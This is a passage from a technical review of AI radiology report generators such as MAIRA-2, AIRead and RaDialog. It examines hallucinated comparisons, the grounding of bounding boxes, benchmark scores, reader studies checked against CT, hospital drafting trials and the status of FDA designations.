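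The benefit of the side view is less clear. A model trained without it had a macro-F1 of 39.1, against 38.8 for the full model on the same films. But the full model did rely on the side view and the technique section for some findings. Its F1 score for effusion fell from 71.4 to 64.7 when the researchers withheld both at test time.

### Why report generators invent comparisons

The last column of the table shows how invented comparisons arise. Suppose that of every 100 training reports on films with an effusion, 40 describe it as "unchanged", 20 describe it as "larger" and 40 make no comparison. A model that receives only the current film has little evidence about change, so it minimizes its loss by giving each wording roughly its frequency in the training reports. Avoiding comparisons would raise its loss, because the radiologists often made them. The model trained without the earlier study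 or the comparison section had no earlier film to compare against, but it still wrote comparisons in 75.8% of its reports.

Training with these inputs reduced the problem but did not remove it. When the researchers withheld both inputs at test time, the model trained with them wrote comparisons in 38.6% of reports, about half as many. Presumably it had learned that reports without this information rarely contain comparisons. When they withheld only the earlier film and report, the rate was 72.9%, so the comparison section alone was enough to prompt most of these statements. Bannur and colleagues suggest that this section determines whether the model describes a change, and the earlier film determines what change it describes.

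Many of the comparisons counted in the 85.6% with all inputs may be correct, so that figure is not a hallucination rate. The scores don't show how many are hallucinated either. If a model without the earlier film guesses "unchanged" and the radiologist wrote "unchanged", RadFact counts the guess as true.

References to the side view follow the same pattern. Radiologists mentioned it in 35.6% of the reports on examinations that included one. A model trained without the side view and the technique section mentioned it in 36.1%. The full model's rate fell to 5.1% when both inputs were removed at test time.

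A trained version of MedGemma-4B has the same problem as MAIRA-2. In examples from *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context* (2025), it described an "interval increase" in effusions and a catheter in "unchanged position" without having received any earlier examination. Developers can also remove comparisons from the training reports, but then the system cannot describe real changes.

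### How MAIRA-2 writes a box

MAIRA-2 can add a box to each finding that has a definite location. Bannur and colleagues divided the image into 100 columns and 100 rows and gave each column and each row its own token. A box around a small left effusion, which appears on the right of the film, might consist of the tokens for column 62 and row 70, which give the top left corner, followed by those for column 88 and row 84, which give the bottom right.

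The decoder generates these tokens the same way it generates words, and it is trained on both with the same cross-entropy loss. That loss depends only on the probability of the correct token, so it is the same whether the remaining probability goes to the neighbouring column or to one on the other side of the chest.

The decoder writes each sentence before its box, so the box cannot be the reason for a statement such as "small left pleural effusion". Once that sentence is in the context, it indicates where the box should go, because effusions usually collect at the base of the lung. The decoder can therefore produce a plausible box, as well as a plausible sentence, from its language prior.

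### Does a box prove grounding?

RadFact counts a box as correct if at least half of its area lies inside the radiologist's boxes for the matching statements. On GR-Bench, a private set of 1,231 examinations, 68.8% of the boxes on correct sentences were correct, but only 33.5% of all sentences with boxes had both the right text and the right location. Dividing 33.5 by 68.8 shows that about 49% of sentences with boxes had correct text, compared with 74.1% of all sentences, with or without boxes. The difference is probably because normal findings need no box and are easier to get right.

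In one example, the indication mentioned a previous pneumothorax. MAIRA-2 received no earlier film, but it wrote that the pneumothorax had cleared. It still drew a box around the whole right lung to mark the pneumothorax.

In another test, MAIRA-2 was given the radiologist's own sentence and only had to complete the box. It covered 84.1% of the correct area, and 68.7% of the area it marked was correct. This is good evidence that the model can locate what a sentence describes, but it is little help in explaining why the model writes the sentences it does. Training on reports with boxes also did not clearly improve the reports that MAIRA-2 wrote without boxes.

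A useful control places every finding where it usually occurs. Seibold, Jaus and colleagues (2026), in *Radiological Report Generation as Grounded Set Prediction*, gave this control the correct list of findings but no image. They compared it with MAIRA-2 and with their own system, CheXTR, which predicts a set of findings and assigns each to one or more of 187 anatomical regions before any text is generated. They counted a hit when the marked area contained the centre of the radiologist's box.

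| Method | MS-CXR: findings named | MS-CXR: hits among those named | VinDr-CXR: findings named | VinDr-CXR: hits among those named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual place, findings supplied | 100% | 93.6% | 100% | 65.0% |
| MAIRA-2 | 71.3% | 91.0% | 31.2% | 86.5% |
| CheXTR | 79.8% | 100% | 38.7% | 96.3% |

On MS-CXR, MAIRA-2 did no better than a method that never used the image, so a high hit rate there proves very little. MAIRA-2 may even have had an unfair advantage. Its developers made their own split of MS-CXR and kept only 24 of the 169 images in the official validation and test sets for testing, so the model had probably trained on many of the others.

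VinDr-CXR is a better test because it comes from a different source. MAIRA-2's hit rate there was more than 20 points above the control's, so its boxes very likely depend on the image. The margin is hard to interpret, however, because MAIRA-2 reported fewer than a third of the findings, and those may have been the easiest to locate. CheXTR's near-perfect hit rates also overstate how precisely it locates findings, since a large anatomical region easily contains the centre of a small box.

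Some systems are trained on explanations to which locations were added after the reasoning was written. For *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (2026), a language model inserted boxes into finished explanations wherever the text mentioned the matching body part. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training, Reasoning, Benchmarking*, had a language model turn the radiologist's report into a chain of reasoning, then inserted the numbers of the image patches that a disease classifier had highlighted. A model trained on such text learns which locations go with which statements, but the training data is not evidence that it reaches those statements by examining those locations.

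A reader who checks a box and finds it correct may also trust the rest of the report more than they should. *MIRROR* (2026), which describes a prototype report generator, shows a grounded finding in the same paragraph as invented details that the system had never measured. A separate checking program could reduce this risk. *Phrase-grounded Fact-checking for Automatically Generated Chest X-ray Reports* (2025) trains a second model to predict from the film whether each reported finding is real and where it is, then compares these predictions with the report.

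### Layer-wise anatomical attention

Instead of asking the decoder to write a location, developers can direct its attention to one. Muñiz-De-León, Rosales-de-Golferichs and colleagues (2025), in *Radiology Report Generation with Layer-Wise Anatomical Attention*, built a small system with a frozen DINOv3 encoder, a linear connector and GPT-2. The encoder turns a 512 × 512 pixel film into a grid of 32 × 32 = 1,024 visual tokens. Two other networks outline the lungs and the heart on the same grid. In each layer l, the decoder adds the resulting mask to its attention scores before the softmax:

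A′ₗ = Aₗ + Bₗ

Bₗ is close to 1 at visual tokens well inside the lungs or heart and 0 at those far outside them. Increasing Bₗ by 1 multiplies a token's weight by about 2.7 before rescaling. The researchers blur the mask heavily in the first layer and gradually less towards the twelfth, so the focus narrows as the decoder processes the image. The mask adds no trainable parameters to the decoder.

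In a trial with 8,000 training examinations, adding the soft mask raised micro-F1 from 0.170 to 0.316 and RadGraph F1 from 0.147 to 0.161. The training loss was almost the same with and without the mask, which again shows that this loss is a poor indicator of clinical accuracy. A stricter mask that blocked all attention outside the lungs and heart did worse than the soft one.

After training on the full dataset, the system reached a micro-F1 of 0.323, compared with 0.581 for MAIRA-2, which is much larger and receives more inputs. The researchers did not train a full-scale version without the mask, so, as they acknowledge, the mask may help mostly by speeding up learning when data is scarce. They also suggest that the mask reduces hallucination, but they did not count unsupported statements, so this is untested.

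The mask is the same for every word, so it favours the lungs even when the decoder is writing about a feeding tube, which should end in the stomach, outside the mask. *MAIRA-Seg* (Sharma, Salvatelli and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by giving the decoder two extra tokens for each outlined structure, including some tubes, and letting it learn when to attend to them. The paper reports better scores than the same design achieves without the outlines.

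### CheXpert Plus and other 2026 comparisons

Wang and colleagues' benchmark, published in October 2026, covers 30 earlier report generators and two versions of their own generator. It uses the 57,783 examinations with a usable findings section from CheXpert Plus, a public collection of 187,711 reports. The test set contains 11,562 of these examinations. The F1 scores below are for CheXpert's disease labels.

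| System | Year | ROUGE-L | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2Gen | 2020 | 0.246 | 0.181 |
| R2GenGPT | 2023 | 0.266 | 0.260 |
| MambaXray-VL-L | 2025 | 0.276 | 0.335 |
| AM-MRG | 2026 | 0.282 | 0.336 |
| MambaXray-PRB-L (Wang and colleagues) | 2026 | 0.274 | 0.338 |

F1 has nearly doubled since 2020, while word overlap has risen by only 15%. The top three systems are too close to rank.

Wang and colleagues also tried 25 language and vision-language models within the R2GenGPT design. The medical model MedGemma-1.5-4B had the highest F1 score, 0.309. Vicuna, from 2023, scored 0.276, ahead of the much newer Qwen3.5-9B at 0.217. A newer or larger decoder evidently does not guarantee better reports, at least in a design developed for an older decoder.

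Their GREEN results need more caution because the error counts for their smaller model may be wrong. They list 3.43 significant errors per report for this model and 4.77 for AM-MRG. False and missing findings account for almost none of this model's errors, but for most of the errors in every other system with a breakdown. GREEN divides the number of matched findings by the sum of matched findings and significant errors. For this model, the average counts give 0.34, but the listed score is 0.27. For the other systems, they give a value close to the listed score.

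MAIRA-2 is not in the benchmark, but Seibold and colleagues tested it on 2,346 MIMIC-CXR examinations, giving every system only one frontal X-ray. They also used OpenI, also known as IU-Xray.

| System | MIMIC-CXR: micro-F1 | MIMIC-CXR: macro-F1 | MIMIC-CXR: GREEN | OpenI: GREEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common training report, no image | 0.037 | 0.008 | 0.188 | 0.649 |
| MedGemma | 0.458 | 0.232 | 0.280 | 0.649 |
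| Qwen3.5 | 0.501 | 0.276 | 0.309 | 0.638 |
| MAIRA-2 | 0.551 | 0.337 | 0.308 | 0.597 |
| CheXOne | 0.592 | 0.339 | 0.317 | 0.608 |
| CheXTR, fixed template | 0.626 | 0.409 | 0.289 | 0.510 |
| CheXTR, small language model | 0.606 | 0.403 | 0.320 | 0.586 |

On OpenI, no system had a higher GREEN score than a single fixed report used for every film. *TransXplainRRG* (2026) reports GREEN scores on IU-Xray of 0.605 for its own system and 0.584 for MAIRA-2. If its test films are comparable, both systems did worse than the fixed report.

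Scores from different papers are rarely comparable. MAIRA-2's macro-F1 on MIMIC-CXR is 0.416 in its developers' tests with all inputs and 0.337 in Seibold and colleagues' tests with one image. The averaging method also matters, since MAIRA-2's micro-F1 of 0.581 is far above its macro-F1, but Wang and colleagues could not determine which method was used for 6 of the 11 other systems in their MIMIC-CXR comparison.

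Scores also depend on which section of the report is evaluated. *Overview of the First Shared Task on Clinical Text Generation* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2024 competition in which one team's label score was 50.5 for the findings section and 39.6 for the impression, while another team's was 49.0 for the findings and 52.7 for the impression. The ranking of systems on the same films can also change with the score used. In *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), a different model came first on each of four scores on one benchmark, and the company's own model led on the score that the company considers most reliable.

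Seibold and colleagues' comparison also bears on whether the image embeddings lack the evidence for a finding or the decoder fails to use it. They trained an ordinary report generator with the same encoder and language model as CheXTR. Its reports had a micro-F1 of 0.540, against 0.606 when the language model wrote from CheXTR's list of findings. A simple classifier on the same type of encoder scored 0.480 at naming specific findings, while the ordinary generator's reports scored 0.364. The encoder could therefore support better detection than those reports achieved. But part of the gap may come from different cutoffs rather than from the decoder misreading the image. The researchers tuned the cutoffs for listing a finding, whereas greedy decoding tends to leave out a finding that is more likely absent than present. A fairer test would give the ordinary generator a similarly tuned cutoff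 for each finding.

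## Radiologists' assessments and hospital use

Automatic scores usually treat the radiologist's report as correct. Human raters can instead judge both the generated report and the radiologist's against the X-ray, and a CT scan from the same day can show where both are wrong. Hospital trials measure how a generated draft affects the report a radiologist signs.

### Five models in a Seoul emergency department

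Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation*, studied 478 adults who came to a Seoul emergency department with fever or respiratory symptoms and had a chest X-ray and a CT scan on the same day. Five models (MAIRA-2, MedGemma, Alibaba's Lingshu, Harvard's MedVersa and AIRead, from the company Soombit.ai) wrote reports from the frontal X-ray alone, without clinical information or earlier images. Three thoracic radiologists then rated these reports and the hospital's original report for each patient, in random order and without knowing the source.

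In the table, a serious miss is a score of 3b on RADPEER, a peer-review scale, meaning the rater found a clinically significant miss and considered it unacceptable. A report is acceptable if it needs only minor edits or none. The percentages are based on 1,434 ratings, three for each patient. The hallucination percentages use 1,425 ratings because the researchers left out three patients whose original reports contained measurements.

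| Source of the report | Median length in words | Serious misses | Acceptable | Hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 5 | 13.9% | 74.3% | 0.1% |
| AIRead | 10 | 5.3% | 84.5% | 0.3% |
| MedGemma | 275 | 16.8% | 71.4% | 5.4% |
| MAIRA-2 | 19 | 24.5% | 65.6% | 17.4% |
| MedVersa | 46 | 25.9% | 63.7% | 12.3% |
| Lingshu | 32 | 43.0% | 41.1% | 11.0% |

AIRead had fewer serious misses than the hospital's own radiologists, and raters accepted more of its reports. The other four models did worse than the radiologists on both measures, though MedGemma came close. Clear writing did not indicate accuracy. Raters rated 88.0% of Lingshu's reports good or excellent for clarity, compared with 78.1% of the radiologists', but Lingshu missed all nine pneumothoraces in the study.

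There are reasons to be careful with AIRead's result. The authors' affiliations include Soombit.ai, and AIRead is not open-source, so outside researchers cannot easily repeat the test. The blinding was probably imperfect, since raters could easily tell a 275-word report from a five-word one. Radiologists in Korea usually write concisely, and AIRead's reports were closest to that style.

The human baseline is also unusual. Residents wrote most of the original reports until February 2024, when a national strike by junior doctors left the work to senior radiologists who already had other duties. Lim and colleagues think this may have made the radiologists look worse than normal. But some radiologists may have seen the CT scan before they finished the X-ray report, which would have made them look better. AIRead had fewer serious misses than either group. Its rate was 5.6% on the residents' films,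 compared with 13.3% for the residents, and 4.4% on the senior radiologists' films, compared with 15.8% for the senior radiologists.

### What the study counts as a hallucination

Lim and colleagues define a hallucination as information that nobody could derive from a single frontal X-ray, such as a reference to a side view, the patient's history, an earlier examination or a measurement. The raters treated an invented pneumothorax as a detection error rather than a hallucination, because a frontal X-ray can show a pneumothorax. Detection errors lower the scores for agreement and acceptability.

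One patient's reports contained both kinds of error. The film showed an effusion and an enlarged heart. MedVersa added a pneumothorax that was not there, which the study marks as a false positive. Lingshu compared the film with an earlier one it had never received, which the study marks as a hallucination. In another case, MedVersa mentioned communication with a physician. Real reports often include such sentences, but a film contains no evidence for them.

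Under this definition, a model could invent a pneumothorax in every report and still have a hallucination rate of zero. MAIRA-2's rate of 17.4% mostly reflects statements for which the model had no evidence at all, so it does not estimate how often the model invents disease. The test conditions made such statements more likely, because MAIRA-2 had learned to write comparisons with earlier films but received none.

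Report length does not explain the differences in hallucination rate between models. MedGemma wrote about 14 times as many words as MAIRA-2, but its rate was less than a third as high. According to Lim and colleagues, the single hallucination that raters marked in a radiologist's report was one reviewer's view of a false-positive finding, not a real hallucination.

### False findings checked against CT

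The same-day CT scans give a better idea of how often the models reported something that was not there. A program extracted the findings from each report, and the researchers compared them with what a radiologist saw on the CT.

| Source of the report | Effusions found, of 202 | False effusions, in 276 patients without one | False lung opacities, in 221 patients without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 87 (43%) | 7 (3%) | 33 (15%) |
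| AIRead | 138 (68%) | 22 (8%) | 65 (29%) |
| MedGemma | 145 (72%) | 69 (25%) | 116 (52%) |
| MAIRA-2 | 88 (44%) | 24 (9%) | 38 (17%) |
| MedVersa | 97 (48%) | 8 (3%) | 29 (13%) |
| Lingshu | 43 (21%) | 27 (10%) | 24 (11%) |

AIRead almost never hallucinated by the study's definition, but it reported a lung opacity in 29% of the patients whose CT showed none. Some of these errors would be hallucinations under the broader definition, which covers any content the image does not support, but not all, because an overlapping shadow on a film can look like an opacity. The radiologists made the same mistake in 15% of these patients. The extraction program may also have counted possibilities as findings, especially in MedGemma's reports, which tend to list several explanations for one abnormality.

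Much of the difference between AIRead and the radiologists is in how readily they report a finding. AIRead found 51 more effusions than the radiologists and reported 15 more false ones, which is probably a good tradeoff in an emergency department. MedGemma found only 7 more effusions than AIRead and reported 47 more false ones, which is probably too many for that setting.

CT also shows small amounts of fluid that may be invisible on an X-ray, so the detection rates understate how well anyone read the X-rays. A finding's absence from a five-word report also doesn't prove that the radiologist missed it. The radiologists mentioned an enlarged heart in only 16 of the 75 patients who had one on CT, while AIRead mentioned it in 65. Some of the radiologists may have noticed it and thought it irrelevant to a patient with a fever. A decoder trained on such reports would also learn to leave out an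 enlarged heart, even when the visual tokens showed it clearly.

### Draft reports in a hospital system

*Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) describes a report generator in daily use, whereas the Seoul study compared finished texts. From November 2023 to April 2024, the generator drafted reports for X-rays of every part of the body in a 12-hospital system at Northwestern University. The draft appeared in the radiologist's usual software, typically about three seconds after processing began, and the radiologist could edit it like a trainee's report.

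The system is small by current standards, with an 86-million-weight vision transformer as its encoder and the 125-million-weight OPT-125M as its decoder. The encoder takes a single 1,024 × 1,024 pixel image, with the current films on the right half and an earlier examination on the left. The decoder's prompt includes the reason for the examination, the time since the earlier one, and the radiologist's name, which presumably helps it match that person's style. The decoder receives features from the encoder, but the article does not specify whether they enter as a visual prefix or through cross-attention.

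The researchers compared 11,980 readings that used a draft with 11,980 earlier readings by the same radiologists. Average documentation time fell from 189.2 to 159.8 seconds, or 15.5%. The margin of error on the 29.4-second saving is 21.5 seconds, so the true saving could be much smaller or larger. Radiologists who did not use the drafts showed no change over the same period, so a general speed-up in the department is an unlikely explanation. But the researchers did not randomly assign radiologists to use the drafts, and a radiologist could choose not to use one for a difficult film.

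Other radiologists reviewed 800 final reports without knowing which half had been written with a draft. They found no significant difference in clinical accuracy or in the rates of omissions and extraneous content. Corrections after signing were similarly rare, with 17 in the assisted reports and 16 in the earlier ones.

These results are for reports that a radiologist had already corrected. The typical chest X-ray draft needed about 31 word changes per 100 words, and the typical draft for other X-rays needed about 63. Many of these changes were probably stylistic, but some may have removed false findings. The study does not count those separately, so it gives no hallucination rate for the drafts.

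A review of this size can also miss rare harm. If the drafts caused one additional serious error in every 1,000 signed reports, the 400 assisted reports that the reviewers checked would contain 0.4 such errors on average, and most samples of that size would contain none. The study is good evidence against a large drop in quality at this hospital system, but weak evidence about rare, serious errors.

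Radiologists might also become less careful as they get used to good drafts. Researchers could test this directly by putting known errors into a sample of drafts, with suitable safeguards for patients, and counting how many remain in the signed reports.

### Finding an unexpected pneumothorax

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the drafts could be used to flag an urgent pneumothorax. For eleven weeks, a second program checked the draft for every new X-ray (97,651 in all) to find any significant pneumothorax that doctors did not already expect. It ran in the background and did not alert anyone.

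The program flagged 78 films, and the radiologist's report confirmed a pneumothorax in 56 of them. The researchers later reviewed all the final reports and found 33 cases that met their criteria and had led to a call to the patient's doctors. The program had flagged 24 of these, a sensitivity of 72.7%. With so few cases, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 85%.

The reported specificity of 99.9% is not very informative, since a program that never flagged anything would reach 100%. The workload is more useful to know, and it was about one flag per day for the whole hospital system. Flags were ready 24 seconds after the examination, while radiologists typically notified the doctors after 24.5 minutes. In one case, the emergency department sent home a patient with a large pneumothorax and called the patient back six hours later.

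Radiologists had described eight of the nine missed cases as small, suspected or uncertain, and the drafts stated that there was no significant pneumothorax. The language prior may have outweighed weak evidence in these cases, or the encoder may have lost a faint line at the edge of the lung. The sensitivity figure does not show which happened. It leaves out any pneumothorax the radiologist missed, because the radiologist's report was the reference.

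Time savings may be larger for longer reports. AuntMinnie's *Generative AI-assisted CT reads cut reporting time* describes a later study of 52,230 CT examinations, which estimated a saving of 5.7 minutes per report.

### Suggestions while the radiologist writes

When a system drafts a full report, the radiologist has to find the errors in it. In *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting*, Pellegrini, Özsoy and colleagues (2026) tried a system that instead suggests the next few words as the radiologist types. The radiologist presses Tab to accept a suggestion or keeps typing.

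RaDialog gives its decoder visual tokens made from the chest X-ray, a short text list of findings from a separate classifier, and the report so far. Three radiologists each reported the same 50 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR twice, once with its suggestions and once without. They accepted about 59% of the suggestions.

| | Writing time without suggestions | With suggestions | Suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
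| Radiologist 1 | 72 seconds | 52 seconds | 68% |
| Radiologist 2 | 143 seconds | 127 seconds | 66% |
| Radiologist 3 | 134 seconds | 147 seconds | 41% |
| Average | 114 seconds | 105 seconds | 59% |

The average time saving of 7.8% was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). Only the first radiologist's saving was significant. All three radiologists, including the one who had slowed down, rated the tool as making them faster.

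Pellegrini and colleagues emphasize a larger time saving of 18.3% on complex reports. However, they defined these as the reports that had taken longest to write without assistance, which can make assistance appear to save time even when it does not. Suppose a film normally takes 100 seconds, but an interruption stretched the unassisted session to 130. If the assisted session takes the usual 100, the saving looks like 23% even if the suggestions did not help. The same effect would make assistance appear to slow down the quickest reports, and the study did find a slowdown of 12.7% for those, though it was not significant. Sorting the films by the number of findings in the original report would avoid this problem. In an analysis that did so, the largest saving, about 23%, was for films with a single finding, which does not fit the idea that assistance helps most with complex cases.

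The suggestions brought the wording slightly closer to that of the original MIMIC-CXR reports (ROUGE-L rose from 0.22 to 0.24). Agreement on findings did not improve. The F1 score was 0.37 with suggestions and 0.40 without, a difference easily explained by chance. No radiologist reviewed the finished reports for errors.

The researchers also found that the film clearly influenced the suggestions, but so did the text already written and the language prior. The tool shows a suggestion only if the decoder gives the predicted words a probability above 0.5. This filter does not separate the film's influence from that of the text and the prior. It is likely to favour stock phrases, which save typing but are the least informative test of whether the system has read the image. Pellegrini and colleagues warn that the risk of plausible but poorly grounded text may be higher with poor-quality films,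 such as those from portable machines in intensive care.

### The wider clinical evidence

There are many other clinical studies, but most are weak. In *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, Huang, Zhu and Ni (2026) reviewed 101 peer-reviewed studies published up to May 2026, 36 of them on chest X-rays. They judged the risk of bias to be low in none of the studies, moderate in 15, high in 72 and serious in 14. Only five studies were prospective or conducted in real use, and only 36 measured anything of direct clinical relevance, such as errors, acceptance or time. Researchers often did not explain what they did with failed or unusable reports, and leaving those out makes a system look safer than it is.

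The reviewers could not combine the results into an overall estimate because no two studies measured the same outcome in a comparable way. The largest reader study they describe collected 8,580 ratings each for generated and radiologist-written chest X-ray reports. Raters accepted 70.5% of the generated reports and 73.3% of the radiologists'. They found false positives in 11.3% of the generated reports and 9.7% of the radiologists', and missed findings in 18.5% and 17.8%, respectively. The model did slightly worse than the radiologists on every measure, a more modest result than AIRead's in Seoul.

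Generated drafts can also take longer to edit than human ones. In a study where a model drafted only the impression, radiologists spent 18.3 seconds editing a generated impression, compared with 12.2 seconds for one that a radiologist had written. They changed about twice as many words in the generated impressions.

In an earlier landmark study from 2025, Tanno and colleagues evaluated Flamingo-CXR, a version of the cross-attention system Flamingo adapted to chest X-rays. According to Huang, Zhu and Ni's summary, at least half of the expert raters considered the generated report as good as the clinician's or better in 77.7% of cases from one collection and 56.1% from another. These figures include ties, so they do not show how often the experts preferred the generated report. Some generated reports and some clinicians' reports contained clinically significant errors. The gap of more than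 20 percentage points between the collections shows how much results can depend on the hospital and the reports used for comparison.

### Why these studies cannot isolate the effect of the architecture

Flamingo-CXR, which does not use a visual prefix, also made significant errors, so such errors are not limited to prefix designs. These studies cannot establish whether a prefix makes them more or less common. The five models in the Seoul study differ in their encoders, decoders, training reports and usual report length, and MAIRA-2 also lacked inputs that it had learned to rely on. Lim and colleagues do not describe how AIRead feeds images to its decoder, so its low rate of serious misses is not evidence for or against any particular design. RaDialog's decoder receives a written list of findings along with its visual tokens, so a correct suggestion could come from either.

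In hospital use, the quality of signed reports also depends on the radiologists who check the drafts, so a poor system with attentive users could lead to better reports than a good system with careless ones. To isolate the effect of the architecture, researchers would have to train two report generators on the same films with the same encoder and decoder, one with a visual prefix and one with cross-attention. Blinded radiologists would then count unsupported statements and omissions in the unedited drafts. Böhle and colleagues trained matched models of this kind on photographs and documents, but did not measure hallucination.

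Unlike the architectural experiments, studies of whole systems can show whether a given product, with given inputs and users, leads to worse reports. The result applies to that product and setting, and may not hold after a software update or at a hospital with different patients.

### FDA designations and clearance

Companies need authorization from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell such software in the United States. Several have obtained a breakthrough device designation, an earlier and much weaker form of recognition. According to the FDA's *Breakthrough Devices Program* page, a designation gives the company more contact with FDA experts during development and priority review of its application. The device must still meet the usual standards of safety and effectiveness before the company may market it. By June 30, 2026, the FDA had granted 1,320 designations, and 210 of these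 devices, about 16%, had received marketing authorization. Many of the other designations are recent, and those devices may still be authorized.

| Company | Designation announced | What the software drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Cognita | March 2026 | chest X-ray reports |
| Aidoc | June 2026 | chest X-ray reports |
| Harrison.ai | November 2026 | radiology reports |

Cognita's breakthrough device designation was reportedly the first for generative AI in radiology (Hall, 2026, *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation*). Aidoc is developing draft reports that cover more than 100 findings, according to Reuter (2026), in *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays*. But Palmer (2026), in *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods*, reports that Aidoc's designation applies only to the detection and description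 of four life-threatening findings.

Harrison.ai's announcement, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), says its drafting software is for investigational use only and is not cleared or approved. The company reports that drafts cut reporting time by 49% in a pilot study, and that they contained 63% of the abnormalities that a radiologist working alone had missed. Neither figure measures how many false findings the drafts added.

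As of early December 2026, no company appears to have announced FDA clearance for software that drafts chest X-ray reports. DeepHealth received clearance in September for a chest X-ray product built on a foundation model, but Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) describes a tool that detects and locates suspected abnormalities, not one that writes reports. Some radiology practices already use uncleared drafting tools in research studies that an ethics board has approved.

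Drafting tools are harder to test than detectors. A pneumothorax detector can be tested on films with and without pneumothorax, but a draft can mention thousands of findings, each with a location, a severity and perhaps a change since the last examination. Cognita's chief executive told Palmer that testing every one would be infeasible. The Stanford radiologist Eun Kyoung Hong, who has evaluated more than ten such models, finds them generally weak at measuring findings and locating them precisely. Hong also worries that radiologists will accept mediocre drafts.

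The FDA is funding research on automated checks of radiology reports. *FDA Awards Cognita Imaging $1.29M to Validate LLM-as-a-Jury Evaluation* (Pennic, 2026) describes an 18-month contract under which several language models will grade human and generated reports from about a million examinations and pass serious disagreements to radiologists. A sample of that size could reveal errors too rare for a study of a few hundred patients to detect. However, language models that compare two reports can overlook a finding that is missing from both. Cognita is developing the method and also has its own drafting software awaiting authorization, so independent groups will need to check the method.
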